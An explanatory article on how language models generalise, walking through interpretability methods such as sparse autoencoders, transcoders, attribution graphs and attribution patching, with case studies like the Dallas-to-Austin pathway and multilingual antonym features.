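# How language models generalise knowledge: evidence from tracing their internal features

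## Features, pathways and what it means to generalise

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its developers choose the design and the training text, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. Nobody writes in the facts or methods that the finished model uses to answer questions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that designers specify how models learn but not what they learn.

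Language models can answer questions that never appeared in their training text. This ability is called generalisation, which means behaving correctly or consistently on inputs that differ from the training data. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained network, try to explain how models do this. They look for the internal parts that lead to an answer, then check whether the same parts are active when the question comes in another language, in another format or inside another task. They disagree about what their findings mean.

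### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words, fragments of words, special characters) and produce new tokens one at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin".

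The model starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each position in the text keeps its own running vector from then on, which researchers call the residual stream. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to them in two steps. If h stands for the vectors as they enter a layer, then

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

where Attn is the layer's attention part and MLP (for "multi-layer perceptron") is its second part. Both steps only add. The vector that comes out at the end therefore equals the vector that went in plus every contribution along the way, apart from some rescaling between steps, and a researcher can ask how much any one part put into the total. From the final vector at the last position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

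Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes a "query", a "key" and a "value" from the vector at every position. The better the query at one position matches the key at an earlier one, the more of the earlier position's value the head adds to the later position. In the Dallas prompt, the model has to produce "Austin" from the vector at "is", and only attention can bring information about "Dallas" or "capital" to that position.

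The MLP layers, by contrast, process each position separately. In the original design an MLP layer computes

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ turns the vector into a much longer list of numbers, σ sets the negative ones to zero, and W₂ turns the result back into a vector of the original length (b₁ and b₂ are constants). Each entry in the long middle list is a neuron. A neuron takes a high value when the incoming vector matches its row of W₁, and then adds its column of W₂ to the residual stream in proportion to that value. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, has 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Newer models use variants of this design, but attention and MLP layers have much the same roles. Barez and colleagues write that attention mostly routes and combines information, while MLP layers often transform it and retrieve facts.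 A whole attention head or a whole MLP layer is called a component, and is much larger than a neuron.

### Neurons, features and superposition

Early researchers found many neurons that apparently stood for more than one concept. In the best-known case, one neuron in an image model responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. When one is active, an observer cannot tell from its value alone which concept it is responding to.

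Many researchers therefore moved from studying neurons to studying features. A feature is a direction in a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) that tends to stand for one recognisable concept, such as "is written in French". The dot product of the activation with that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. A neuron is the special case where the direction lies along a single axis. Researchers usually find features by training a second, simpler model, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list.

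Barez and colleagues count a direction as a feature only if it correlates with a concept and strengthening or suppressing it also changes the behaviour that goes with that concept. They caution that a direction that makes a model refuse requests need not be the only way the model represents refusal, and that some concepts do not seem to lie along straight directions. These cautions apply to every map of features.

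The usual explanation for why a network spreads its concepts over shared neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which a team at Anthropic set out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). If each neuron stood for one concept, a network with 1,000 neurons could hold at most 1,000 concepts, as the popular explainer *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* points out. The hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap a little. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

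Features with overlapping directions interfere with one another, but this causes little error as long as few features occur at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three features, all colours, and only two neurons. Suppose the three directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. If one feature is present at strength 1, it reads 1 and each of the other two reads −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. Setting negative numbers to zero, as the σ in an MLP layer does, removes both false readings. If two features are present together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, the directions cancel and the activation is the same as if none were. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, report the same dependence in toy models, which are small networks that researchers train on artificial data. When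 features are sparse (rarely present), the trained networks represent more of them than they have dimensions.

It is unclear whether superposition occurs in large language models. Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one possible cause. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also draws this distinction. Shi and colleagues point out that rotation alone can make neurons polysemantic. For example, if two neurons each respond to one of two features at right angles, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, even though each feature still has its own dimension and the two do not interfere. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis in large models, and they note that SAE-style methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Nick Cammarata,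 who helped to propose the hypothesis, rejects it in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the things a neuron groups together are mostly related.

### Pathways and circuits

To understand how a model arrives at its answer, one needs to know which features act on which, not only which are present. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Dallas activate features for Texas. These, together with features for "capital", activate features that promote the output "Austin". A chain like this, from the prompt to the answer, is called a pathway. They identified this pathway from an attribution graph, a diagram for one prompt that shows how strongly each feature influenced other features and the answer.

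A circuit is the set of units, such as components, neurons or features, responsible for a behaviour. Barez and colleagues define it as part of the model's network of computations, with units as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. They distinguish two kinds of circuit research. In one, researchers collect many prompts that test a single ability, such as comparing two numbers, and look for the smallest set of components that preserves the model's score on them. In the other, they trace features on a single prompt. The difference matters for claims about generalisation because a circuit that accounts for an average score over a thousand prompts may miss what the model does on unusual ones, while a detailed map of one prompt doesn't show whether the model processes other prompts the same way.

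### Four kinds of generalisation

In learning theory, "generalisation" has a fairly narrow core meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes generalisation theory as the study of why networks with enormous capacity do well beyond their training sample, and gives a separate chapter to out-of-distribution inputs, which differ systematically from the training data. With language models, the word covers at least four abilities, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

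The most modest form of generalisation is handling the same content in a different wording, format or language. A model that can name the capital of Texas in English might also be able to do so in Turkish, or when the question is a blank cell in a table.

Transfer from one task to another is more demanding because the content changes too. For example, a bare sum, a word problem about shopping and working out when a two-hour film ends all require addition. A model could use one method for all three, or it could have learned three separate methods from three kinds of text.

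A model can also generalise by combining facts. It may have learned from one document that Dallas is in Texas and from another that Austin is the capital of Texas. If the answer to the Dallas prompt was not in its training data, the model has to combine these two facts to produce it.

The last kind of generalisation appears after the main training. Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on curt replies to billing questions, and the model becomes curt about poetry as well. This counts as generalisation even if the company didn't want it, because the narrow training has changed the model's behaviour consistently across inputs that the examples never covered.

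### A table or a rule

For all four kinds, correct answers alone don't show whether a model has learned a rule or memorised the answers. Two-digit addition is the clearest case. There are 100 whole numbers from 0 to 99, so a model could store every sum of two of them in a table of 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. Or it could store only the 10 × 10 = 100 sums of single digits and a way to combine them. For 47 + 38, it would look up 7 + 8 = 15, keep the 5 and carry the 1, then look up 4 + 3 = 7 and add the carry to get 85. Both models would give the same answers to all 10,000 questions. Three-digit sums can distinguish them, because a full table would need a million entries while the digit method would still need 100.

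Testing a model on sums that were not in its training data can rule out a memorised table of answers, but not a collection of narrow rules. The model could have one rule for numbers that end in 0, another for doubling, another for adding a small number to a large one, and dozens more, which together might cover every sum in the test. With a commercial model, outside testers also often have no way to check which sums the training text contained.

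Partial scores are ambiguous in the same way. Of the 100 pairs of single digits, 55 add up to less than 10, so a model that adds digit by digit but never carries gets 55% of the two-digit sums right. A model that has memorised 5,500 of the 10,000 entries gets the same score. In this case, though, a tester can tell the two models apart by looking at their mistakes. The model that never carries fails on 47 + 38 and every other sum where the last digits add up to 10 or more, while the other model fails on whichever sums it hasn't memorised.

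"Rule" and "memory" are ends of a scale. The digit method follows a rule but also contains a memorised table of 100 sums. Similarly, a small rule, that order doesn't matter, cuts a memorised table from 10,000 entries to 5,050 because sums such as 47 + 38 and 38 + 47 share an entry.

Barez and colleagues point out that results on a finite test set do not establish the mechanism behind them, which is the main reason to examine a model's internals. Doing so helped with the Dallas prompt, where "Austin" could have come from two steps of inference or from a half-remembered sentence. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of a real two-step pathway and a shortcut operating at the same time.

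### Three views and where they part

Researchers draw different accounts of generalisation from such findings. These accounts differ mostly in emphasis, and the same researchers often report evidence for more than one, as with the shortcut just mentioned.

On the first view, models generalise because very different inputs activate the same abstract features, so a model processes a question in French and the same question in English through shared steps. Lindsey and colleagues lean towards this view, and describe the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as highly abstract and as carrying over between different contexts.

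On the second view, a model's competence consists of many narrow rules, each of which works for a limited range of inputs. The model handles a new input correctly only when enough of these rules apply to it.

On the third view, generalisation is visible in single neurons. Cammarata argues that most neurons have one main job and group related things together. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model as SAE features, which lends some support to working with neurons directly.

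Experiments bear on several questions that divide these views. One is whether tasks whose circuits have many units in common share a method, or only the processing that any English sentence requires. If they share a method, the overlap should predict which new inputs a model will handle correctly, whereas a collection of narrow rules should fail in places that no such prediction covers. Another is whether the pathways found by current methods extend to tasks that take hundreds of steps, since most of these methods explain the choice of one token, as Barez and colleagues note. A third is whether a narrow lesson in fine-tuning might spread because it strengthens an existing broad feature or because it adds new rules that apply too widely. The most practical question is whether anyone can use knowledge of a model's features to make it better at complex and nuanced tasks, which have no fixed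 set of right answers to memorise.

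## How a pathway through a model is traced and tested

Most experiments on these questions use either attribution graphs, as in the Dallas example, or attribution patching, which scores a model's own units by how much each one affects an answer. Researchers then often compare the highest-scoring units between tasks. Both methods rely on approximations that can fail.

### From activations to a list of features

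A sparse autoencoder takes one activation x, a vector with perhaps a few thousand entries, and passes it through two matrices, an encoder E and a decoder D:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and b and c are constants. The list f has one entry per feature and is usually much longer than x. Each column of D is one feature's direction, so x̂ is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how active that feature is. With the columns of D held to length 1, training minimises

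‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The term with λ adds a penalty for every active feature, which pushes most entries of f to zero. A low λ gives a close reconstruction from many features at once, which is hard to interpret, while a high λ gives a few features that miss much of x. The researcher chooses λ, so the resulting list of features depends partly on that choice and other settings. A person or a language model then reads the texts on which each feature is most active and guesses what they have in common to label it.

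An SAE describes what is present at one point in a model but not how the model computed it. Between the features of one layer and those of the next there is an MLP whose neurons mix them together. For this reason Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the methods paper behind the Dallas study, used transcoders instead. A transcoder reads the same vector x as an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's output y:

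a = JumpReLU(Ex)

ŷ = Da

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The transcoder's features replace the MLP's neurons, so a researcher can calculate how much one feature contributes to another by multiplying their weights.

Ameisen and colleagues used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. If a(k) stands for the features that read at layer k, the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

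ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty of λ tanh(c‖Dᵢ‖aᵢ) for each feature i, where aᵢ is the feature's activation and Dᵢ is its decoder vectors joined into one. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty depends more on how many features are active than on how strongly they activate.

Letting each transcoder feature write to many layers shortens the pathways, because models often repeat or amplify the same information from layer to layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from ordinary transcoders had a chain of seven steps of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read. However, Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other over several layers in the longer graph, and if the model itself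 does this, the shorter graph leaves it out.

### The replacement model

Replacing every MLP output with the transcoder's prediction gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for an 18-layer research model, using texts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's top prediction matched the original's about half the time. Small errors in early layers grow in later ones.

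To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model so that it reproduces the original model's output exactly on that prompt. At each layer and position, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the predicted one, as a fixed quantity called an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each position attends to each earlier one) and the rescaling between layers at their values from the original model's run.

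The corrected version matches the original model by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected version to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point but can diverge further away. The error nodes can also be large. Their biggest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was still 21.7%.

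### Edges, pruning and grouping

Once attention and rescaling are frozen, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, from the prompt's tokens and from error nodes. These are the edges of the attribution graph. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activation. The factor w(s→t) adds up every direct route from what s writes to what t reads, either along the residual stream or through the frozen attention heads. With invented numbers, suppose a Texas feature receives 6 from Dallas features, 1 from features for "state" and −0.5 from an error node. Its total input is 6.5. If its threshold is 2, it becomes active at 6.5, and the three edges account for all of it.

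Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune. They take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. If M is the resulting matrix, M² contains the strengths of all two-step routes, M³ those of all three-step routes, and so on. The total influence of one node on another is the sum

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the answer, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This cuts the number of nodes roughly tenfold and the number of edges roughly five-hundredfold. The 80% is arbitrary, as they acknowledge, and it makes a large difference to what a reader sees. One graph had 55 nodes at that setting and 236 at 95%.

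Finally, a person groups similar features into "supernodes". In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes an invented acronym, and three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the fact that the word starts with D matters for the acronym, so the three features become one supernode. The researchers tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all their cases.

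### The Dallas example

The full graph for the Dallas prompt contains one more step than the short chain from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found that the "capital" group activates features that promote the names of capitals in general, which they labelled "say a capital". The "say a capital" and "Texas" groups both feed into a "say Austin" group. The graph also contains a shortcut, in which Dallas contributes to the answer without the Texas step, as a memorised association would.

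The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it against Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting the features to a negative multiple of their original values. When they inhibited "Dallas", the Texas and "say Austin" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but had little effect on the Texas features. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model's completions were no longer capitals.

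The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph with California features in the middle. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Other swaps also worked, although some needed much stronger activation. In those cases, the new features represented something other than a US state.

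The Sacramento result is the best evidence here that the model combines two facts. If the model had only memorised a sentence about Dallas and Austin, swapping in features from a prompt about Oakland should not have made it answer with California's capital. The later steps evidently work with whichever state is represented. However, the swap doesn't measure how much of the original answer, "Austin", came through the Texas features and how much through the shortcut. Earlier studies of such questions also found real two-step inference, to a degree that varied with the context.

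Some of the other results are weaker evidence than they look. In these experiments the researchers hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, and Ameisen and colleagues point out that the direct effect of one feature on the next is then almost bound to agree with the graph. This may partly explain the drop in Texas features after inhibiting Dallas. Effects further along the chain do test the graph, and Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's answers. Setting a feature to zero often wasn't enough to change an answer, so the researchers used negative multiples of its original value. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this was necessary because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

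A larger sample gave similar results. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) wrote 100 questions of the same form, 50 about US states and 50 about countries, and traced them in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They had a language model group the features, and it found a group for the intermediate state or country for 97 of the 100 questions. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling them raised it, which would be unlikely if the groups were wrongly labelled. This test matters because the annotating model was also given the prompt, so it could have guessed which group to look for.

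### What the graphs miss

The published examples are a selected sample. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their case studies as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism occurs in some contexts. They also call the selection "undoubtedly a biased sample" shaped by what their tools can detect. We therefore can't infer from these cases how often the model uses abstract features, since prompts it handles less cleanly are probably more common among those the graphs failed to explain.

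Error nodes hide some computations altogether. Ameisen and colleagues tried a prompt that used scrambled capitals to ask for malware, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The text was unlike most of the transcoder's training data. This is a serious problem for studying generalisation, because the method works worst on unusual inputs, which best distinguish a general rule from a narrow one.

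The graphs also show only active features, so they leave out suppressed features even when the suppression is why the model gave its answer. In Haiku, features for well-known people and places suppress "can't answer" features, which are then missing from the default graph for a confident answer. To find these missing features, the researchers compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin".

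Some steps in a graph may not exist in the real model. Ameisen and colleagues disabled features one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the graphs' predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good but low enough that some steps could be wrong. They also disturbed the real model and the replacement model in the same way. One layer later, the two models' responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The differences grew considerably over further layers, so long pathways are less certain than short ones.

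Another risk is that features chosen from one prompt's graph may not explain the model's answers to similar prompts. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, an independent replication by the interpretability company Goodfire, applied the method to GPT-2 Small, a smaller version of GPT-2 XL, on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier researchers had found neurons in this model that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it. Goodfire found features that respond to larger numbers, but the strongest feature behind the answer "18" promoted high numbers almost regardless of the starting year, and would support 62 even if the war began in 1790. Another feature contributed only for starting years from 1706 to 1714. Goodfire had chosen its features from the graph for 1711, so it may have found the ones that suit that year, while others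 take over for other years.

### Tracing attention

Because attention patterns are frozen in an attribution graph, the graph can show that a head carried information from one position to another, but not why the head attended there. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traced the answer "B" to a "B" earlier in the prompt, but did not show how the model identified the correct option.

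A head's attention score has a form that allows a finer analysis. The score is the dot product of a query and a key, and both are linear functions of the residual stream. If the vector at each position is a sum of feature directions v with strengths z, the score (before the model turns scores into an attention pattern) becomes

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ zⱼ sᵢⱼ + terms for constants

sᵢⱼ = (W_Q vᵢ) · (W_K vⱼ) / √d

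Here i runs over features at the query position and j over features at the key position, W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices, and d is the dimension of the query vector. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives this formula for SAE features. Each sᵢⱼ depends only on weights and measures how strongly feature i makes the head attend to feature j.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this analysis to attribution graphs and recorded how much each head contributes to each edge. On the question about the war, they found heads that attend to "correct answer" features, which were active on the option 1945. They supported this by moving those features to other options and observing the model's answer. They also asked the model whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended strongly when the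 object and the colour matched, and others when they clashed. They found no clear evidence of the process they had expected, in which the model works out the colour and compares it with the one in the question. The same heads also helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, so the model uses at least some of the same machinery to check statements about two very different subjects.

The method still has gaps. A score shows why a position attracted attention but not why it attracted more than competing positions. Kamath and colleagues used SAEs at every layer instead of transcoders to keep the number of routes manageable, so influence through the MLPs is no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. Error nodes also kept them from fully seeing how the "correct answer" features arise.

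Other researchers look for simpler descriptions of the same heads. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* search for the few directions that make a head attend to a token. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built *HeadVis*, an interactive tool for inspecting individual heads. These methods are not standard everywhere. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features in an image generator, still treats attention patterns as constants.

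Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, instead changed the model by training existing models further with a penalty on every attention link between tokens, while keeping prediction quality close to its original level. A 7-billion-parameter model kept only 0.44% of its links. Circuits for particular tasks then needed up to four times fewer heads and about a hundred times fewer connections. This suggests that much of ordinary attention is redundant. However, the extra training may have changed how the model does a task, so a circuit in the sparse version is only indirect evidence about the original.

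### Automatic labels

Annotating one graph by hand takes a researcher one to two hours, which is a major reason the evidence consists of case studies. An automated method from Patel and colleagues costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a denser one. One language model call describes each feature from example texts, and further calls sort the descriptions into groups. The method was tested on 15 graphs that people had already annotated. When a language model had to match group descriptions to features and texts, the automatic groups scored as well as the human ones or slightly better.

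That tests whether groups are coherent, which is easier than getting the mechanism right. The method ignores where in the prompt a feature is active and which features influence which. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show structure that other researchers had already found. Patel and colleagues also ran it on 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a language model pick ten graphs for review, and judged two of them interesting. Labels that take little effort to produce can help researchers find hypotheses and check a known pathway across a hundred prompts, but they don't replace interventions.

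### Attribution patching

Attribution patching needs no second model. It starts from a pair of prompts, such as the Dallas question (the "clean" prompt) and the Oakland question (the "altered" one). The researcher chooses a score m, here the model's raw output for "Austin" minus its raw output for "Sacramento". The direct way to measure a neuron's role is activation patching: run the clean prompt, replace the neuron's activation u with its value u′ from the altered prompt, and see how m changes. This takes one run per neuron, or 307,200 runs for GPT-2 XL. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

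effect of u ≈ (u′ − u) · ∂m/∂u

The gradient ∂m/∂u is the rate at which m changes as u changes slightly. Every number in the formula comes from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training.

The estimate is wrong when the effect of a small change in u doesn't predict the effect of a large one. Suppose m = min(u, 1), so m rises with u until u reaches 1 and then stays flat. If u is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the altered one, replacing the clean value with the altered one lowers m from 1 to 0, a true effect of −1. But the curve is flat at u = 3, so the gradient is zero and attribution patching estimates the neuron's effect as zero.

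A common remedy is EAP-IG, short for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. "Edge" refers to its original use on connections between units, but researchers can apply the same idea to the units themselves. It moves the model's input vectors in n small steps from one prompt to the other and averages the gradients along the way:

effect of u ≈ (u′ − u) · (1/n)(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

where gₖ is the gradient ∂m/∂u at step k. If u in the example takes the values 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 on the way, the gradients are 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 1/3. Multiplying by (0 − 3) gives −1, the correct effect. In a real network, every unit changes at once along the way, so the result remains an estimate.

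The choice of prompts determines what either version can find. Units for "capital" are probably about equally active for Dallas and Oakland, so u′ − u is near zero and their scores are too, although the model's answer depends on them. Keeping Dallas and changing "capital" to "largest city" would raise their scores and lower those of the units for Texas.

To turn scores into a circuit, researchers rank the units and keep the top ones, either a fixed share or as many as they need to preserve the behaviour. Draye and colleagues, who ranked components by activation patching, kept enough to account for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. Researchers then set the remaining units to a fixed value, such as zero or an average. Draye and colleagues tried both and reported whichever gave the smaller circuits. Ameisen and colleagues cite earlier work in which such seemingly minor choices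 strongly affected how well a circuit appeared to explain a model.

### Measuring overlap

With a circuit for each of two tasks, a researcher can ask how much they share. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It runs from 0 for circuits with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. Some overlap arises by chance. If each circuit is a random share p of all units, about p² of the units fall in both and 2p − p² in at least one, so the expected overlap is close to

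p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

For circuits that each contain 1% of a model's neurons, this is 0.01/1.99, or about 0.005. In a model with 100,000 neurons, each circuit would have 1,000 neurons, and the two would share about 10 by chance. If they shared 100, the overlap would be 100/1,900, or about 0.05, which is about ten times the chance level.

Larger circuits overlap more by chance. Two circuits that each contain a random half of a model's components have an expected overlap of 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. The same overlap would be remarkable between circuits that each contain only 1% of the model's neurons. A difference in size also limits how high the overlap can be. A circuit of 1,000 units that lies wholly inside one of 10,000 has an overlap of only 0.1.

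The measured overlap between two prompts' learned features can also be too low. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them, because the transcoder had split "say 'during'" into several features for different contexts. Larger transcoders split concepts more finely. Two prompts could therefore go through the same step in the model and still have few features in common.

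## The view that models generalise through shared abstract features

The case for shared abstract features rests mainly on Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. If this view is right, two prompts with the same meaning but no words in common should activate some of the same features somewhere in the model, and a researcher should be able to take features from one prompt and use them in the other. In its announcement of the study, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic wrote that Claude sometimes thinks in a conceptual space shared between languages, and suggested that it has a kind of universal "language of thought". *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2025) proposes more broadly that models place inputs with similar meanings near one another, even when the inputs are different kinds of data, such as text and images.

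### The opposite of "small"

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Each prompt ended with an opening quotation mark, so the next token had to be the answer.

The three attribution graphs have the same outline. Features on the word "small" (or "petit", or "小") represent its meaning as a size. A group of antonym features in the middle layers, at the final position, combines with these size features to activate features for "large". A parallel pathway tracks the language of the prompt. In the French prompt, it starts from features for an opening quotation mark in French text and leads to features that promote the French word for "large".

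The model seems to represent an operation (find the antonym), an operand ("small") and an output language separately. The researchers tested this by swapping each one while keeping the other two unchanged.

To change the operation, they replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt asking for a synonym of "small". In all three languages, the model then gave a synonym of "small" in the original prompt's language. To change the operand, they replaced the size features on the word "small" with heat features from an English prompt about "hot", and the model gave the opposite of "hot", again in the original prompt's language. To change the language, they replaced the features in the first few layers that detect the language of the context with those for another language. The model still gave the opposite of "small", but in the new language.

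The first two swaps are the most informative because the new features came from English prompts but still worked in French and Chinese. If Haiku had a separate antonym routine for each language, synonym features from English prompts should have had no effect on the Chinese routine, or should have made the model answer in English.

However, the synonym swap worked only when the synonym features were far more active than normal. The researchers set them to six times their activation in the English synonym prompt, though about four times was enough to change the model's answer. The model probably never reaches such a state by itself, so we should be careful about inferring from the swap how it normally chooses an operation. Still, the answer changed at about the same strength in all three languages. If the features belonged mainly to English, we would expect French and Chinese to need a higher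 strength.

The individual features also match less well than the outline suggests. Lindsey and colleagues counted 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. A feature can be active in every language but influence the answer too little in one of them to be kept in that graph. Some of the other 17 may have fallen just below the cutoff. Still, the claim that the three circuits are very similar is better supported for groups of features than for individual ones.

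The swaps show that the antonym features matter, but not how they carry out the central step of turning "small" into "large". The features seem to do this by changing where attention heads attend, which attribution graphs don't capture.

### Translated paragraphs

Three short prompts could be a special case, so Lindsey and colleagues ran a broader test. They collected paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. They recorded every feature active anywhere in each version. Then, for each layer and each pair of languages, they calculated the Jaccard index of the two versions' features. As a baseline, they did the same for pairs of unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. The relevant measure is the difference between the two figures, because features that are active on almost any text raise both.

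Translations shared more features in the model's middle layers than in its first or last layers. This makes sense if the first layers assemble tokens into words and the last layers turn meanings back into tokens, since both jobs depend on the language. Translations also shared more features in Haiku than in a smaller model. The increase was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, the pairs without a common alphabet. A model can't match words in these pairs by spelling, so the increase suggests that larger models rely more on meaning.

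This test is broader than the antonym experiment but gives less evidence about how the model produces its output. It shows that the model represents the content of a paragraph and its translation in similar ways, but not that it goes through the same steps to continue them. For example, a feature for texts about football would count as shared between a paragraph on football and its translation, however the model used it. Part of the difference between the two models could also come from their feature lists, because each model had its own transcoder.

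### Is the shared space English?

Most language models learn from far more English than any other language. Perhaps the "abstract" features are English ones, and the model translates a French question into English, answers it and translates the answer back. Such a model would still generalise across languages, but its languages would share less than the first view claims.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, looked for such a detour in Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta whose training text was about 90% English. One of their tasks was to translate single words. A prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and then gave a fifth, such as "fleur" (flower), for the model to translate. To see what the model was computing along the way, they used a method called the logit lens. It takes the step that normally turns the final vector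 into token probabilities and applies it to the vector h at an earlier layer:

p = softmax(Uh)

Here U is the matrix that gives each token in the vocabulary a raw score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

In the largest Llama-2 model, which has 80 layers, the probabilities were nearly uniform for the first 40. From about layer 41 to layer 70, the English word "flower" was more probable than the Chinese "花", and the Chinese word became more probable only in the last ten layers. The same pattern appeared when the model filled in a missing word in a Chinese sentence, a task that involves no translation.

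This looks like translation through English, but Wendler and colleagues concluded otherwise. They measured how much of each vector bears on the choice of the next token at all, a quantity they call token energy:

E² = (average cos² between h and the tokens' vectors) / (average cos² among the tokens' vectors)

E measures how closely a vector resembles the tokens' vectors, which are the rows of U. It is 1 when the vector resembles them as much as they resemble one another. In the middle layers E was only about 0.2, so most of what the model represented there had little to do with any particular word in any language. The paper therefore proposes that the model works with concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because of the training data.

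The logit lens can easily make a concept vector's lean toward English look like a translation step. Suppose the vector gives "flower" a raw score of 20 and "花" a raw score of 17. Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between probabilities, so the gap of 3 makes "flower" e³ ≈ 20 times as probable as "花". The lens would then show almost only English, even though the vector supports both words.

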